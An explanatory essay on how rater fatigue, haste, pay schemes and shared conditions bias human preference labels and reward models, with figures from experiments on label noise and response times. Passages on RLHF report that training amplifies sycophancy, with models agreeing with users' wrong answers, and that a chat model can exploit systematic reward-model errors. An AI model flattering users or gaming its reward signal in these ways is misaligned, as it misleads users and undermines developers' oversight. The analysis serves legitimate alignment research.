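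In the main experiment, 1,000 workers earned 50 cents each for proofreading an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar if they found at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. They spotted 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who had no such offer. Workers who got the extra dollar whatever they found also spotted 1.3 more, which suggests that higher pay can increase effort even when it doesn't depend on performance.

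Ho and colleagues think that workers treat all pay as conditional, because a dissatisfied customer can reject their work, keep the money and damage their approval rating. They tested this by telling some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic payment. When no bonus was offered, those workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than others who had to guess what would be good enough. This suggests that a vague threat of rejection makes people more careful.

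Accuracy was the only thing those workers could guess at, but many raters also have to worry about speed. A worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a manager had warned team members they would lose their jobs unless they worked faster. In the survey, 86 per cent said the standards for keeping their position were somewhat or very unclear, and 31 per cent had been suspended, usually without pay. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that content moderators at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had to be 97 per cent accurate while a new rule stopped them asking each other too many questions. A rater in that position has to work out whether being slow or being inaccurate is the more serious risk, and managers can measure speed much more easily.

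High pay doesn't necessarily bring job security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that offer lawyers, coders and bankers $150 an hour or more to train models, in jobs that can disappear with little warning.

Bonuses didn't always work in Ho and colleagues' experiments. A five-cent bonus made no difference to proofreading, and a bonus for finding every mistake that others found brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. Bonuses also did little for transcribing handwriting or heavily accented speech. People who spent longer on those transcription tasks weren't noticeably more accurate, whereas proofreaders found about 0.4 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest running a small trial first to see whether people who spend longer on a task do better work.

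That advice is sensible but hard to follow with preference labels. Noticing that the soothing tax reply never mentions the penalty is much like proofreading, so a bonus for care would probably help. Deciding how much comfort the man needs may be more like understanding a strong accent, where people soon do as well as they can. The developer can't run the trial for that question because he has no measure of quality to compare with the time spent.

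### Bonuses for agreement

The proofreading bonus partly rewarded workers for agreeing with each other, and it worked because careful readers find the same misspelt words. Such a bonus is less suited to preference labels, which have no right answer to check against and on which careful people can reasonably disagree.

Suppose a rater thinks the man needs the soothing reply but expects 70 per cent of her colleagues to choose the blunt one. She earns a bonus if her choice matches that of a colleague the vendor picks at random. By her estimate, answering honestly gives her a 30 per cent chance of the bonus, and choosing the blunt reply gives her a 70 per cent chance. She therefore has a financial incentive to choose the reply she expects most colleagues to choose, whichever one she thinks is better.

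Suppose 30 of every 100 raters prefer the soothing reply. If half of those 30 reason this way, the vote moves from 70–30 to 85–15, and the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry model roughly doubles, from 0.85 to about 1.73. The reward model would learn a strong preference where the raters' actual preference is mild. The developer would see raters agreeing more often and might well conclude that the labels had improved.

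Raters who are paid a bonus for agreement can also guess wrong about each other. If they all assume that hurried colleagues pick the longer reply, they all have a reason to pick it, even if most of them prefer the shorter one. The bonus could then spread the effects of haste to raters who weren't in a hurry.

Penalties for disagreement carry the same risk, and they do affect workers' behavior. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Shaw and others tried four ways of tying pay to performance. Only the one that penalized workers for disagreeing with others made a statistically significant difference.

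Hidden test questions avoid some of this. In the handwriting task, the bonus depended on one of two images, and workers didn't know which. A developer could include comparisons where one reply gets the penalty rules wrong. But if he also tests raters on tone, the "correct" answer is only what his staff preferred, and raters will learn to guess the staff's preference instead of giving their own.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

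A rater who needs to be both quick and accurate may be tempted to let a chatbot do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for this in 2026. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said it forbids using language models to complete projects and immediately removes anyone it catches. The report is based on internal documents and interviews with a few people, so it can't show how common the practice is or that deadlines cause it. One dismissed contractor spoke of needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work.

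If a rater asks a chatbot which reply to a tax question is better and copies its answer, the label records the chatbot's choice. Whether she was tired, angry or rushed then matters little, and adjusting for her state can't recover a judgment she never made. AI-made labels can be useful, but a developer who paid for a human opinion will weight this label as if it were one.

Vendors' efforts to catch this could make things worse for honest raters. One internal document bars reviewers from using AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and work that a contractor finished very quickly. So a rater may lose pay for working slowly on one project and be suspected for working fast on another. Her speed may only reflect practice, as it probably did for the image checkers on Mechanical Turk.

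Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on several companies' models and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Deliberate sabotage does about twice the damage of random clicking. If one rater in 20 clicked at random, the blunt reply's share would fall from 70 per cent to 69, or to 68 if that rater always picked the reply he thought worse. Both effects are small, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

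### Who should pay for haste

Some raters hurry because a timer forces them to, and others because they want to finish sooner or earn more. Their labels may be equally poor, so the reason for hurrying doesn't justify weighting them differently in training, though it does affect who should bear the cost of a poor label.

When a deadline causes careless work, the vendor or the developer chose that deadline, presumably to save money. If they then cut the rater's pay or suspend her, she loses income because of their choice. The deadline may not save them much. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a five-minute label costs $1.25 in wages. If the developer gives hurried labels half weight, he spends $2.50 for the equivalent of one full-weight label, the same as he would spend on a label that took ten minutes. Giving the rater ten minutes would therefore cost him no more in wages, provided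 the extra time makes her label reliable.

A rater who has plenty of time but clicks through a batch to collect more fees has less excuse, and it seems fair to withhold her bonus. But a lot of haste falls between these cases. Only 30 per cent of the raters in the survey said they earned anything while waiting for tasks, and about two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting. Someone who has spent the morning waiting without pay has good reason to rush through the tasks that arrive in the afternoon, so the vendor's way of paying her has much the same effect as a timer.

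A developer could measure how much its deadline affects labels by giving some randomly chosen raters twice as long for the same comparisons, at full pay. If their labels differ from the other raters' labels, the deadline is responsible. The test should use new raters, because in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed.

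## Whether the effect disappears when many labels are pooled

In a pool of hundreds of thousands of labels, mistakes with no common direction cancel out, as in the jury theorem. But a late shift or a tight deadline can push many raters the same way, and then adding more raters can make the majority less likely to be right. If tired raters identify the better tax reply only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 of them is right about 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

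Something similar happened in experiments where people looked for rare items, which they tend to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several people's judgments reduced errors in almost every condition, even though they shared the same bias. The exceptions were at the extremes in one of the two studies. When only 10 per cent of the items were the kind people were looking for, larger groups missed more of them, because the average person already usually missed them.

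A majority vote can pick the better response even when labelers share a bias. But a reward model also learns from the size of the majority, so a bias too weak to change the winner can still change the scores.

### Three points that stay

In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an altered state affects a fifth of the labels (f) and moves each by 15 points (d), so an even split becomes 53 to 47. The number of labels doesn't appear in their formula, f × d, because extra labels only reduce chance error. With 100 labels the standard error is about 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish the 3-point shift from chance. With 10,000 it is half a point, and the developer can be confident that raters slightly prefer the soothing reply, although rested raters have no preference between the two replies.

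Developers rarely collect thousands of labels on one pair, and the usual method assumes that one label per pair is enough, as Wu notes in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Labels are instead pooled across pairs, when the reward model learns what the winning replies have in common. Random mistakes across thousands of pairs don't favour any particular kind of reply. But a preference for soothing replies recurs wherever one reply is more soothing than the other, so the reward model learns it like any other preference.

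Adding rested labels helps because it lowers f. If 2 per cent of the labels are affected instead of 20, the shift is only 0.3 points, which hardly matters. Collecting more labels on the same schedule leaves f unchanged. Opposite shifts could also cancel, for example if tired raters lean towards the soothing reply and equally many angry raters lean just as far towards the blunt one. This is unlikely, because it would have to happen separately for each kind of question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let d vary with the prompt, so it could be near zero for holiday itineraries and large for questions from frightened people with tax problems. A small average shift across the whole dataset could hide a large one on some prompts.

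### How training enlarges a small gap

Those three points produce a gap of only about 0.12 between the two scores, but the last step of training can turn this into a much larger difference in behaviour. How much larger depends on the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. When the penalty is weak, even a slight advantage in score is enough to greatly change how often the model gives a reply.

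*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard formula for the result of this process if it runs to its optimum. Training multiplies the original model's odds of giving one reply over another by e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the soothing reply by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the original model gave the two tax replies equally often, the trained model gives the soothing one 77 per cent of the time. With a strength of 1, it would do so 53 per cent of the time, the same share as in the labels.

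Training magnifies real preferences in the same way, which limits the damage. Suppose 70 per cent of rested raters prefer the blunt reply and the tired labels bring that down to 67. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds in favour of the blunt reply fall from about 4,800 to one to about 1,200 to one, and no user would notice. A three-point shift matters when raters are nearly evenly divided, as they often are on questions of tone, which are much of what developers still ask people to judge.

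The formula also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues say that real systems have neither. But they checked the direction of the effect on public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a chat model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

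This is decent evidence that selection pushes a model further in whatever direction its reward model already leans. It isn't evidence about tired or angry raters, because nobody recorded the raters' states, and the lean may have had other causes. The inputs to the pooling formula are still only illustrative. The closest real measurement is the time-of-day pattern at Bing, where judges scored single web pages.

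### Raters who share their conditions

Raters at the same vendor often work to the same timer, on the same shifts, with the same upsetting material. Their labels may therefore resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the replies. Survey researchers allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the information in a sample:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of people in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same cluster, where 0 means the answers are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

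On an evenly matched pair, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. The clustering leaves the three-point shift unchanged but makes it much harder to detect. Three points is nearly twice the standard error for 1,000 independent raters, but less than half the standard error for 48. Hiring more people at the same vendors barely helps. With a ρ of 0.1, five clusters can never provide more information than 50 independent raters, however large the clusters grow. Spreading the work over more vendors would help, unless they all set the same deadline.

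Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue from surveys, where answers about attitudes tend to cluster by interviewer, and suggest that people who share a workplace cluster more tightly. Their guess is reasonable, but if ρ were 0.01, the same workforce would be equivalent to about 334 independent raters.

When evaluators share biases, pooling their labels reduces random error more than it reduces bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts the random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel is almost as biased as one person.

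Replacing the raters with several AI judges wouldn't restore independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on about 5 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors.

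### Raters who contradict themselves

If unreliable labels were just noisier versions of reliable ones, both kinds would have the same average, and pooling them would be harmless given enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated model answers or the harmfulness of prompts on scales of about 100 points.

They first compared the ratings one person gave to two nearly identical items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating. For the other three, which asked for the same thing in different words, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15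 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these, as when one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. Only four looked like misreading or confusion about the task. These are the researchers' interpretations, and a tired rater could have given any of these inconsistent scores.

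They then gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score by comparing how widely the person's ratings varied within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how widely a random selection of that person's ratings varied. The more consistent raters, those with scores below the median, rated prompts as more harmful than the others did, by 13.19 points out of 100. Because the inconsistent raters were more permissive on average, pooling the two groups equally gives a result about 6.6 points below the consistent raters' average, however many people take part.

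Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers also simulated panels of five. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. These results don't show which verdicts were right. The consistency score may also penalise careful raters, since someone who distinguishes sharply between trivial and serious breaches of privacy will give widely varying ratings within that theme.

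Age, sex, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference between raters, so a developer couldn't have used them to identify the inconsistent ones. The theme mattered more than the person. Passing states such as tiredness or anger could have played a part, but Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure them. They note that the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

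### Swapped choices and reversed labels

Wu asked 50 people recruited online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a justification, but on four of each person's comparisons it secretly showed the rejected answer instead. In 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, the person's justification didn't mention that anything was wrong. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star over an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate.

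"Unnoticed" may be too strong. In about a third of the swaps, the justification fitted the answer the person had actually chosen, and 40 per cent of the participants showed some awareness of the trick, during the task or afterwards. Some probably suspected a glitch and carried on. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, so many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between. The results suggest that many people hold such preferences weakly, but the swaps came after the choice, so they don't show that the original labels were wrong.

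In a separate experiment, Wu trained small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu measured the harm by the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The margin halved when 16 per cent of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. The share of pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

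The ranking holds up because random reversals can't be expected to change the winner until they reach half of the labels. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the blunt tax reply, and 30 of the labels are reversed at random. The blunt reply still wins by 58 to 42, although the gap in scores falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Suppose instead that 30 randomly chosen labels all become votes for the soothing reply, perhaps because those raters were too tired for anything else. Only 21 labels change, since nine were already for the soothing reply, but the blunt reply now loses by 49 to 51.

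Wu didn't test errors that favour one kind of reply, so the range from a sixth to a third isn't a safe level for errors caused by fatigue or anger. In one test that came a little closer, reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest left it mostly intact. If a bad mood mainly causes errors on close calls, those errors could do more damage than the same number of random ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives some reason to expect errors to be unevenly spread, because people disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts.

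### Errors with a direction

Recent experiments suggest that random labelling errors do fairly little harm to reward models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed about a third of 300,000 preference labels, and performance still improved with scale along the same trend, though averaging out the noise probably takes more comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25 per cent random noise remained competitive on standard tests.

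Random errors still make the trained model worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small chat model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They had a second AI model judge its answers against those of a model trained on unaltered labels. The model won 46 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of its labels had been reversed at random, and about 35 per cent when 30 per cent had been. Random errors may also produce a systematic bias. As Wu reversed more labels, up to 30 per cent, the smaller reward model's scores became more closely tied to the length of the answer, apparently because length was an easy pattern to fall back on.

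Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences, and compared labels reversed at random with labels reversed according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as tired raters might favour a soothing tone whatever the reply says. They measured how far the direction of the learned preference was from the true one. This error was about 0.15 with correct labels. Ordinary training raised it to 0.38 on randomly reversed labels and to 0.59 on labels reversed according to the feature. Correcting for the overall share of reversed labels brought the estimated strength of the preferences closer to the truth, but did not change either error in direction.

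*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a test closer to a plausible effect of fatigue. The researchers reversed labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. When 20 per cent or more of the labels were reversed, a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training. A developer who chose such a method on the assumption that tired raters make random mistakes could therefore get worse results than with ordinary training.

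The same distinction matters when a program does the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. A chat model can learn to trigger such an error by producing that property, which it can't do with a random error. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors in such programs can slow training, stop it improving or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. Human labels teach a chat model through the reward model's scores, so the reward model could learn a lean towards soothing replies and the chat model could exploit it in the same way, though these experiments didn't involve human raters.

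Some shared errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in how people used the rating scale, and it made almost no difference. This matches the earlier example of a tired rater who scores everything a point higher but still picks the same reply. A shift can distort a reward model trained on comparisons only if it favours one kind of reply over another.

Ordinary testing may miss a shift that remains after many labels are pooled. Developers usually check a reward model by how well it predicts labels they kept out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same raters in the same conditions, the test has the same bias. A reward model that had learned the tired raters' preference for soothing replies would then score better on the test than one that hadn't.

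## Detecting a rater's state and reweighting the labels

Developers who want to give less weight to labels from tired, angry or rushed people first have to identify those labels. They can't observe tiredness or anger directly, so they have to infer them from signs such as the time of day, the speed of a click or the wording of a complaint. Each sign can have other causes, some of which are reasons to trust a label more.

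### Clocks, test questions and tone

Time stamps are the easiest signal to get, because many datasets already contain them. They show how long a rater has been labelling and when she last stopped, but not what she did during the gap. She could have spent a twenty-minute gap resting or working for another company, and a rater in her first hour may have just finished a full shift elsewhere. Long hours cause tiredness, but even an accurate count of them doesn't measure how tiredness affects the labels. At Bing, an extra hour of work was associated with higher scores during the day and lower scores overnight.

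Known-answer items, such as a hidden test pair in which one tax reply gets the penalty rules wrong, measure accuracy directly, but a single session contains few of them. Suppose a rater usually gets 90 per cent right and sees 20 in a session. If tiredness cuts her accuracy to 80 per cent, she will still get 17 or more right about 41 per cent of the time. On a normal day, she will get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore infer little from one rater's session, but with 200 raters he would have 4,000 answers from the seventh hour of a shift, and a ten-point drop would be obvious. These items can't show whether raters favour soothing replies, because no answer key covers tone.

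Repeated items work for questions of taste. If a rater sees the same pair twice and changes her mind, she probably held at least one of the two opinions weakly. But she may remember her first answer and repeat it, and if she leans towards soothing replies all afternoon, her answers will be consistent. Repeats reveal the lean only if she sees the pair in different states, for instance in the first and last hours of a shift.

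Asking raters how they feel can reveal things that timing data don't capture, such as a quarrel with a brother. But the answers depend on how well the rater understands her own state and whether she has reason to be honest. A rater who expects to lose work if she admits she is exhausted will say she is fine. Reported mood can also mislead, as in the experiments on creative tasks, where workers who said they were happy did worse.

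When the rater is a user, the tone of a message is often the only clue to their state. Software can easily spot swearing and capital letters, but these reflect how a person expresses himself as much as how he feels. It would flag the man who swore at the chatbot over his penalty notice and miss a user who is just as angry but always writes politely. Tone also doesn't show whether a user is angry at the answer or about something else. To find that out, the developer has to look at what the complaint is about.

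### What the rater read

The path a rater takes through the text is a more informative signal. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the prompt and both replies, so people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people online to compare 10 pairs each, which gave three labels for each of 1,000 pairs.

Raters reread something in 54 per cent of comparisons, most often the reply they ended up choosing. Those who reread tended to agree with the other raters, while those who went back and forth between the two replies or read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) tended to disagree. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast reading as possibly poor work and repeated rereading as possible uncertainty. The second flag is risky, since rereading in general went with agreement in their own results.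 Agreement also doesn't show that a label is accurate, because three people who skim the same opening lines may well agree.

The share of words a rater looked at was a poor signal. Low coverage can mean that the rater was careless, or that one reply was so bad that she didn't need to finish it. Raters skipped about 22 words of the reply they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. Coverage was nearly the same among raters who agreed and those who disagreed.

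Reading traces are more useful for showing which parts of a reply a rater missed. If the blunt tax reply mentions the penalty in its last paragraph and the rater never uncovered that paragraph, the developer has evidence of a mistake that doesn't depend on which reply she picked or how she felt. Bernheim and Rangel require this kind of evidence before an analyst sets a choice aside. But some people in a pilot study complained that the blurring slowed them down, and a rater who has to uncover every line may not read as she normally would. Ten comparisons are also too few to show how reading changes with fatigue, and nobody recorded the participants' states.

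### Fast because sure, or fast because careless

Response time, the time a rater takes to give a label, takes no extra work to record, and psychologists have a well-developed theory of it. They often explain the timing of simple choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a rater who compares two replies gathers evidence for one or the other. The evidence fluctuates at random, but on average it drifts towards the reply she prefers, and it drifts faster the more she prefers it. She chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold, which is higher for cautious raters than for hasty ones.

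Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas. Let v be the rate of drift towards the blunt reply and a the threshold, so that the rater picks the blunt reply when the evidence reaches +a and the soothing one when it reaches −a. Then

P(blunt preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−2av)

The drift-diffusion model predicts the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av, and it also predicts how long each choice takes.

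It also gives a way to recover the strength of a preference. Count each choice of the blunt reply as +1 and each choice of the soothing one as −1. When the rater chooses, the evidence is always at +a or −a, so its average final value is a times the average choice. But evidence builds at an average of v per minute, so its average final value is also v times the average response time. The two must be equal:

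a × mean choice = v × mean time

mean choice ÷ mean time = v ÷ a

If the threshold is the same for every label, dividing the average choice by the average time gives the strength of the preference, up to a constant that doesn't affect which reply scores higher. This helps most when choices alone provide little information. Li and colleagues give the example of a shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. A customer who skips instantly probably likes the product less than one who hesitates.

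This works only if the threshold stays fixed, and haste is a change in the threshold. The table shows four raters comparing the tax replies. Times are in seconds and exclude reading, and a threshold of 1 means normal caution.

| Rater | Drift towards blunt reply | Threshold | Picks blunt reply | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, mild preference | 0.425 | 1 | 70% | 57 |
| Same preference, in a hurry | 0.425 | 0.5 | 60% | 15 |
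| Very strong preference | 4.06 | 1 | 99.97% | 15 |
| Tired, notices half the difference | 0.2125 | 1 | 60% | 59 |

A rater who averages 15 seconds may be almost certain or barely trying. The developer should give her labels more weight in the first case and less in the second. If he assumes that a hurried rater is using normal caution, he will overestimate her certainty. Her average choice is 0.21 and her average time is 0.25 minutes, so the formula gives a drift of 0.85, twice the true figure.

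The tired rater's labels are as unreliable as the hurried rater's, but she takes 59 seconds, which is too close to the rested rater's 57 to tell them apart. If tiredness mainly dulls attention in this way, response time won't detect it.

With enough labels, a developer could separate caution from preference. The choices alone give a × v, the formula above gives v ÷ a, and their product is v squared. Li and colleagues tested this kind of estimator and found that it performed less consistently than one that assumes a fixed threshold. However, each of their simulated people had a fixed threshold, as the second estimator assumes. The method also needs many labels on similar pairs from the same rater in the same state, which preference datasets rarely contain.

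Reading time can easily hide a few seconds of hesitation. In the comparisons that de Langis and colleagues used, the two replies together averaged about 270 words, which would take roughly a minute and a half to read at their participants' pace. Laboratory studies often treat the time before a decision begins as constant, which is reasonable for pictures of snacks but much less so for replies of different lengths.

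### How well response-time methods work

Several groups have built the drift-diffusion model into preference learning since 2024. Li and colleagues took three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, fitted the model to each participant, and simulated a system that had to find the participant's favourite option within a fixed total time. The system made fewer errors on all three datasets when it used response times as well as choices. The improvement came from choices where the participant had a strong preference, and response times added little when the participant liked the options about equally. This limits the value of response times here, because a rater's passing state distorts close choices most.

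*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used response times to predict the choices of people who were not in the model's training data. Its real data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices, the model was 63.1 per cent accurate on new people without response times and 70.5 per cent accurate with them. The model used the same fixed threshold for everybody.

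Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a way to train reward models on choices and response times together, without needing several labels on each pair. In one set of simulations, adding response times cut the average squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 for the hastiest raters (a threshold of 0.5) and from 20.2 to 10.1 for the most cautious (a threshold of 2.5). However, all the raters within each simulation were equally cautious. The response times were simulated even in a test based on a real dataset of image comparisons, so the results show what the method can do if the drift-diffusion model is true.

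In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) partly answer the question of what happens when the threshold varies. They developed a method to estimate the average preference of a crowd in which each anonymous person might give only one label, and tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. On a scale where 1 means that the estimate weighs money and delay in exactly the right proportion, the score levelled off at about 0.993 with choices alone and reached 0.998 with response times added. The gain was small because choices alone left little room for improvement.

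Their method assumes that everyone has the same threshold and estimates it from the data. If people's thresholds differ, the estimate moves towards the lowest one as the data grow, however few people have it. A few raters rushing to meet a deadline could therefore determine the threshold that the developer uses to interpret everyone's labels. Echenique and colleagues call such hidden differences "not harmless" and propose estimating a separate threshold for each group that the developer can observe, such as people doing the same type of task. They didn't try grouping raters by deadline or by hour of the shift, though these would be natural groups. None of these four methods allows a person's threshold to change with her state.

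*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a weaker assumption, that within a group of similar labels, such as those from one rater, a faster choice means a stronger preference. A habitually quick rater then doesn't skew the results, because the method never compares her times with anyone else's. Grouping by session as well would account for a rater who is hastier in the evening than in the morning, but not for one who speeds up halfway through a session. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary reward model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

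It then failed on the most relevant test, when Kaufmann and colleagues applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies from language models. Response time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. They suspect the labelling procedure was the cause, because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons for it, which lengthened the recorded times. They may be right, and a simpler task might give a better result. But this is the only one of these experiments that used real response times on language-model replies, and the others are not enough reason for a developer to reweight labels by speed.

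### Reliability weights

Suppose the developer has nevertheless identified a group of labels that he trusts less. He can add a reliability factor, β, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

A rested, careful rater has a β of 1, and someone who clicks at random has a β of 0. When the blunt reply's score is 0.85 higher, a rater with a β of 0.3 picks it 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a rater with a β of 1. β can vary by rater or by state, such as the last hour of a shift. The developer can estimate β along with the scores if people in different states label some of the same pairs.

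Her labels carry much less information than that drop might suggest. A β of 0.3 shrinks the effect of any difference between the replies to three-tenths of its normal size, so the developer's estimate of that difference is about 3.3 times less precise for the same number of labels. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of labels, he needs about 11 (3.3 squared) of her labels to learn as much as he would from one careful label.

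This holds when the two replies are close. When one reply leads by 3 points, careful raters pick it 95 per cent of the time, so another careful label adds little, and two or three of the unreliable labels add as much. A single discount for all tired labels would therefore be too mild for close pairs or too harsh for easy ones. The formula adjusts the discount to each pair.

In the drift-diffusion model, β is the ratio of the rater's threshold to the threshold under normal caution. The hurried rater in the table has a β of 0.5, so on a close call her label is worth a quarter as much as a careful one, but she also decides in about a quarter of the time. If the developer weights her labels correctly, he gets about as much from each minute she spends deciding as he would from a careful rater. Her haste still costs him money because he pays for reading time again with every label.

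Applying a reliability factor has a different effect from counting a label at half weight. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 rested raters and 60 of 100 tired ones preferred the blunt reply. Half weight for the tired labels gave 67 per cent, because they still pulled the answer towards an even split. With a β of about 0.48 for tired raters, both groups' results fit the same score gap of 0.85. If the developer has estimated that β from many other pairs, the tired labels support the rested raters' 70 per cent, and he keeps information that dropping them would have lost.

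But this treats tiredness as noise. If tired raters lean towards soothing replies by ten percentage points, they would also prefer the blunt reply by 60 to 40, so the developer couldn't tell a lean from noise using this pair. He could tell using a pair on which 70 per cent of rested raters prefer the soothing reply. About 60 per cent of tired raters will prefer it if tiredness only adds noise, and about 80 per cent will if tiredness adds a lean.

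If tired raters lean toward soothing replies, correcting for that lean is better than giving their labels less weight. The developer can add a term to the formula for tired labels that depends on how much more soothing one reply is than the other. He estimates the term's size along with the scores, and leaves the term out when the reward model scores new answers. This removes the lean without losing any labels, but only if he has picked the right feature. If tired raters actually favour short replies, a term for soothing ones won't correct for that.

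The size of the correction matters too. Suppose a fifth of the labels lean by 5 points and the developer corrects them by 15. Uncorrected, those labels would have moved the overall result by 1 point, but after the correction it is off by 2 points in the other direction.

### Agreement and the choice of raters

Agreement between raters could also help decide how much weight each label deserves, and it requires no information about anyone's state. Four workers had labelled each comparison in MultiPref, and Kaufmann and colleagues used their level of agreement to measure how strong the preference was. Their reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than an ordinary one on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and matched the ordinary model with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. When they instead used the workers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear, the gain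 was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Their method keeps the comparisons on which raters disagreed and treats them as weak preferences. Filtering them out is simpler but can worsen a bias that raters share. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a soothing and a blunt reply on a set of pairs, but tired labels have raised the soothing reply's share to 53 per cent. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which four raters all agree, they will agree on the soothing reply for 7.9 per cent of pairs and on the blunt one for 4.9 per cent. About 62 per cent of the remaining pairs then favour the soothing reply, so filtering has increased the bias from 3 points to 12.

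A developer could instead send each item, before it is labelled, to whoever is in the best condition to judge it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes a system that does this by ranking people on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In tests with simulated annotators on five standard tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and predicting who survived the Titanic, the system produced fewer labelling errors than ignoring mood and fatigue did. It also improved the trained model's accuracy, but by a smaller amount.

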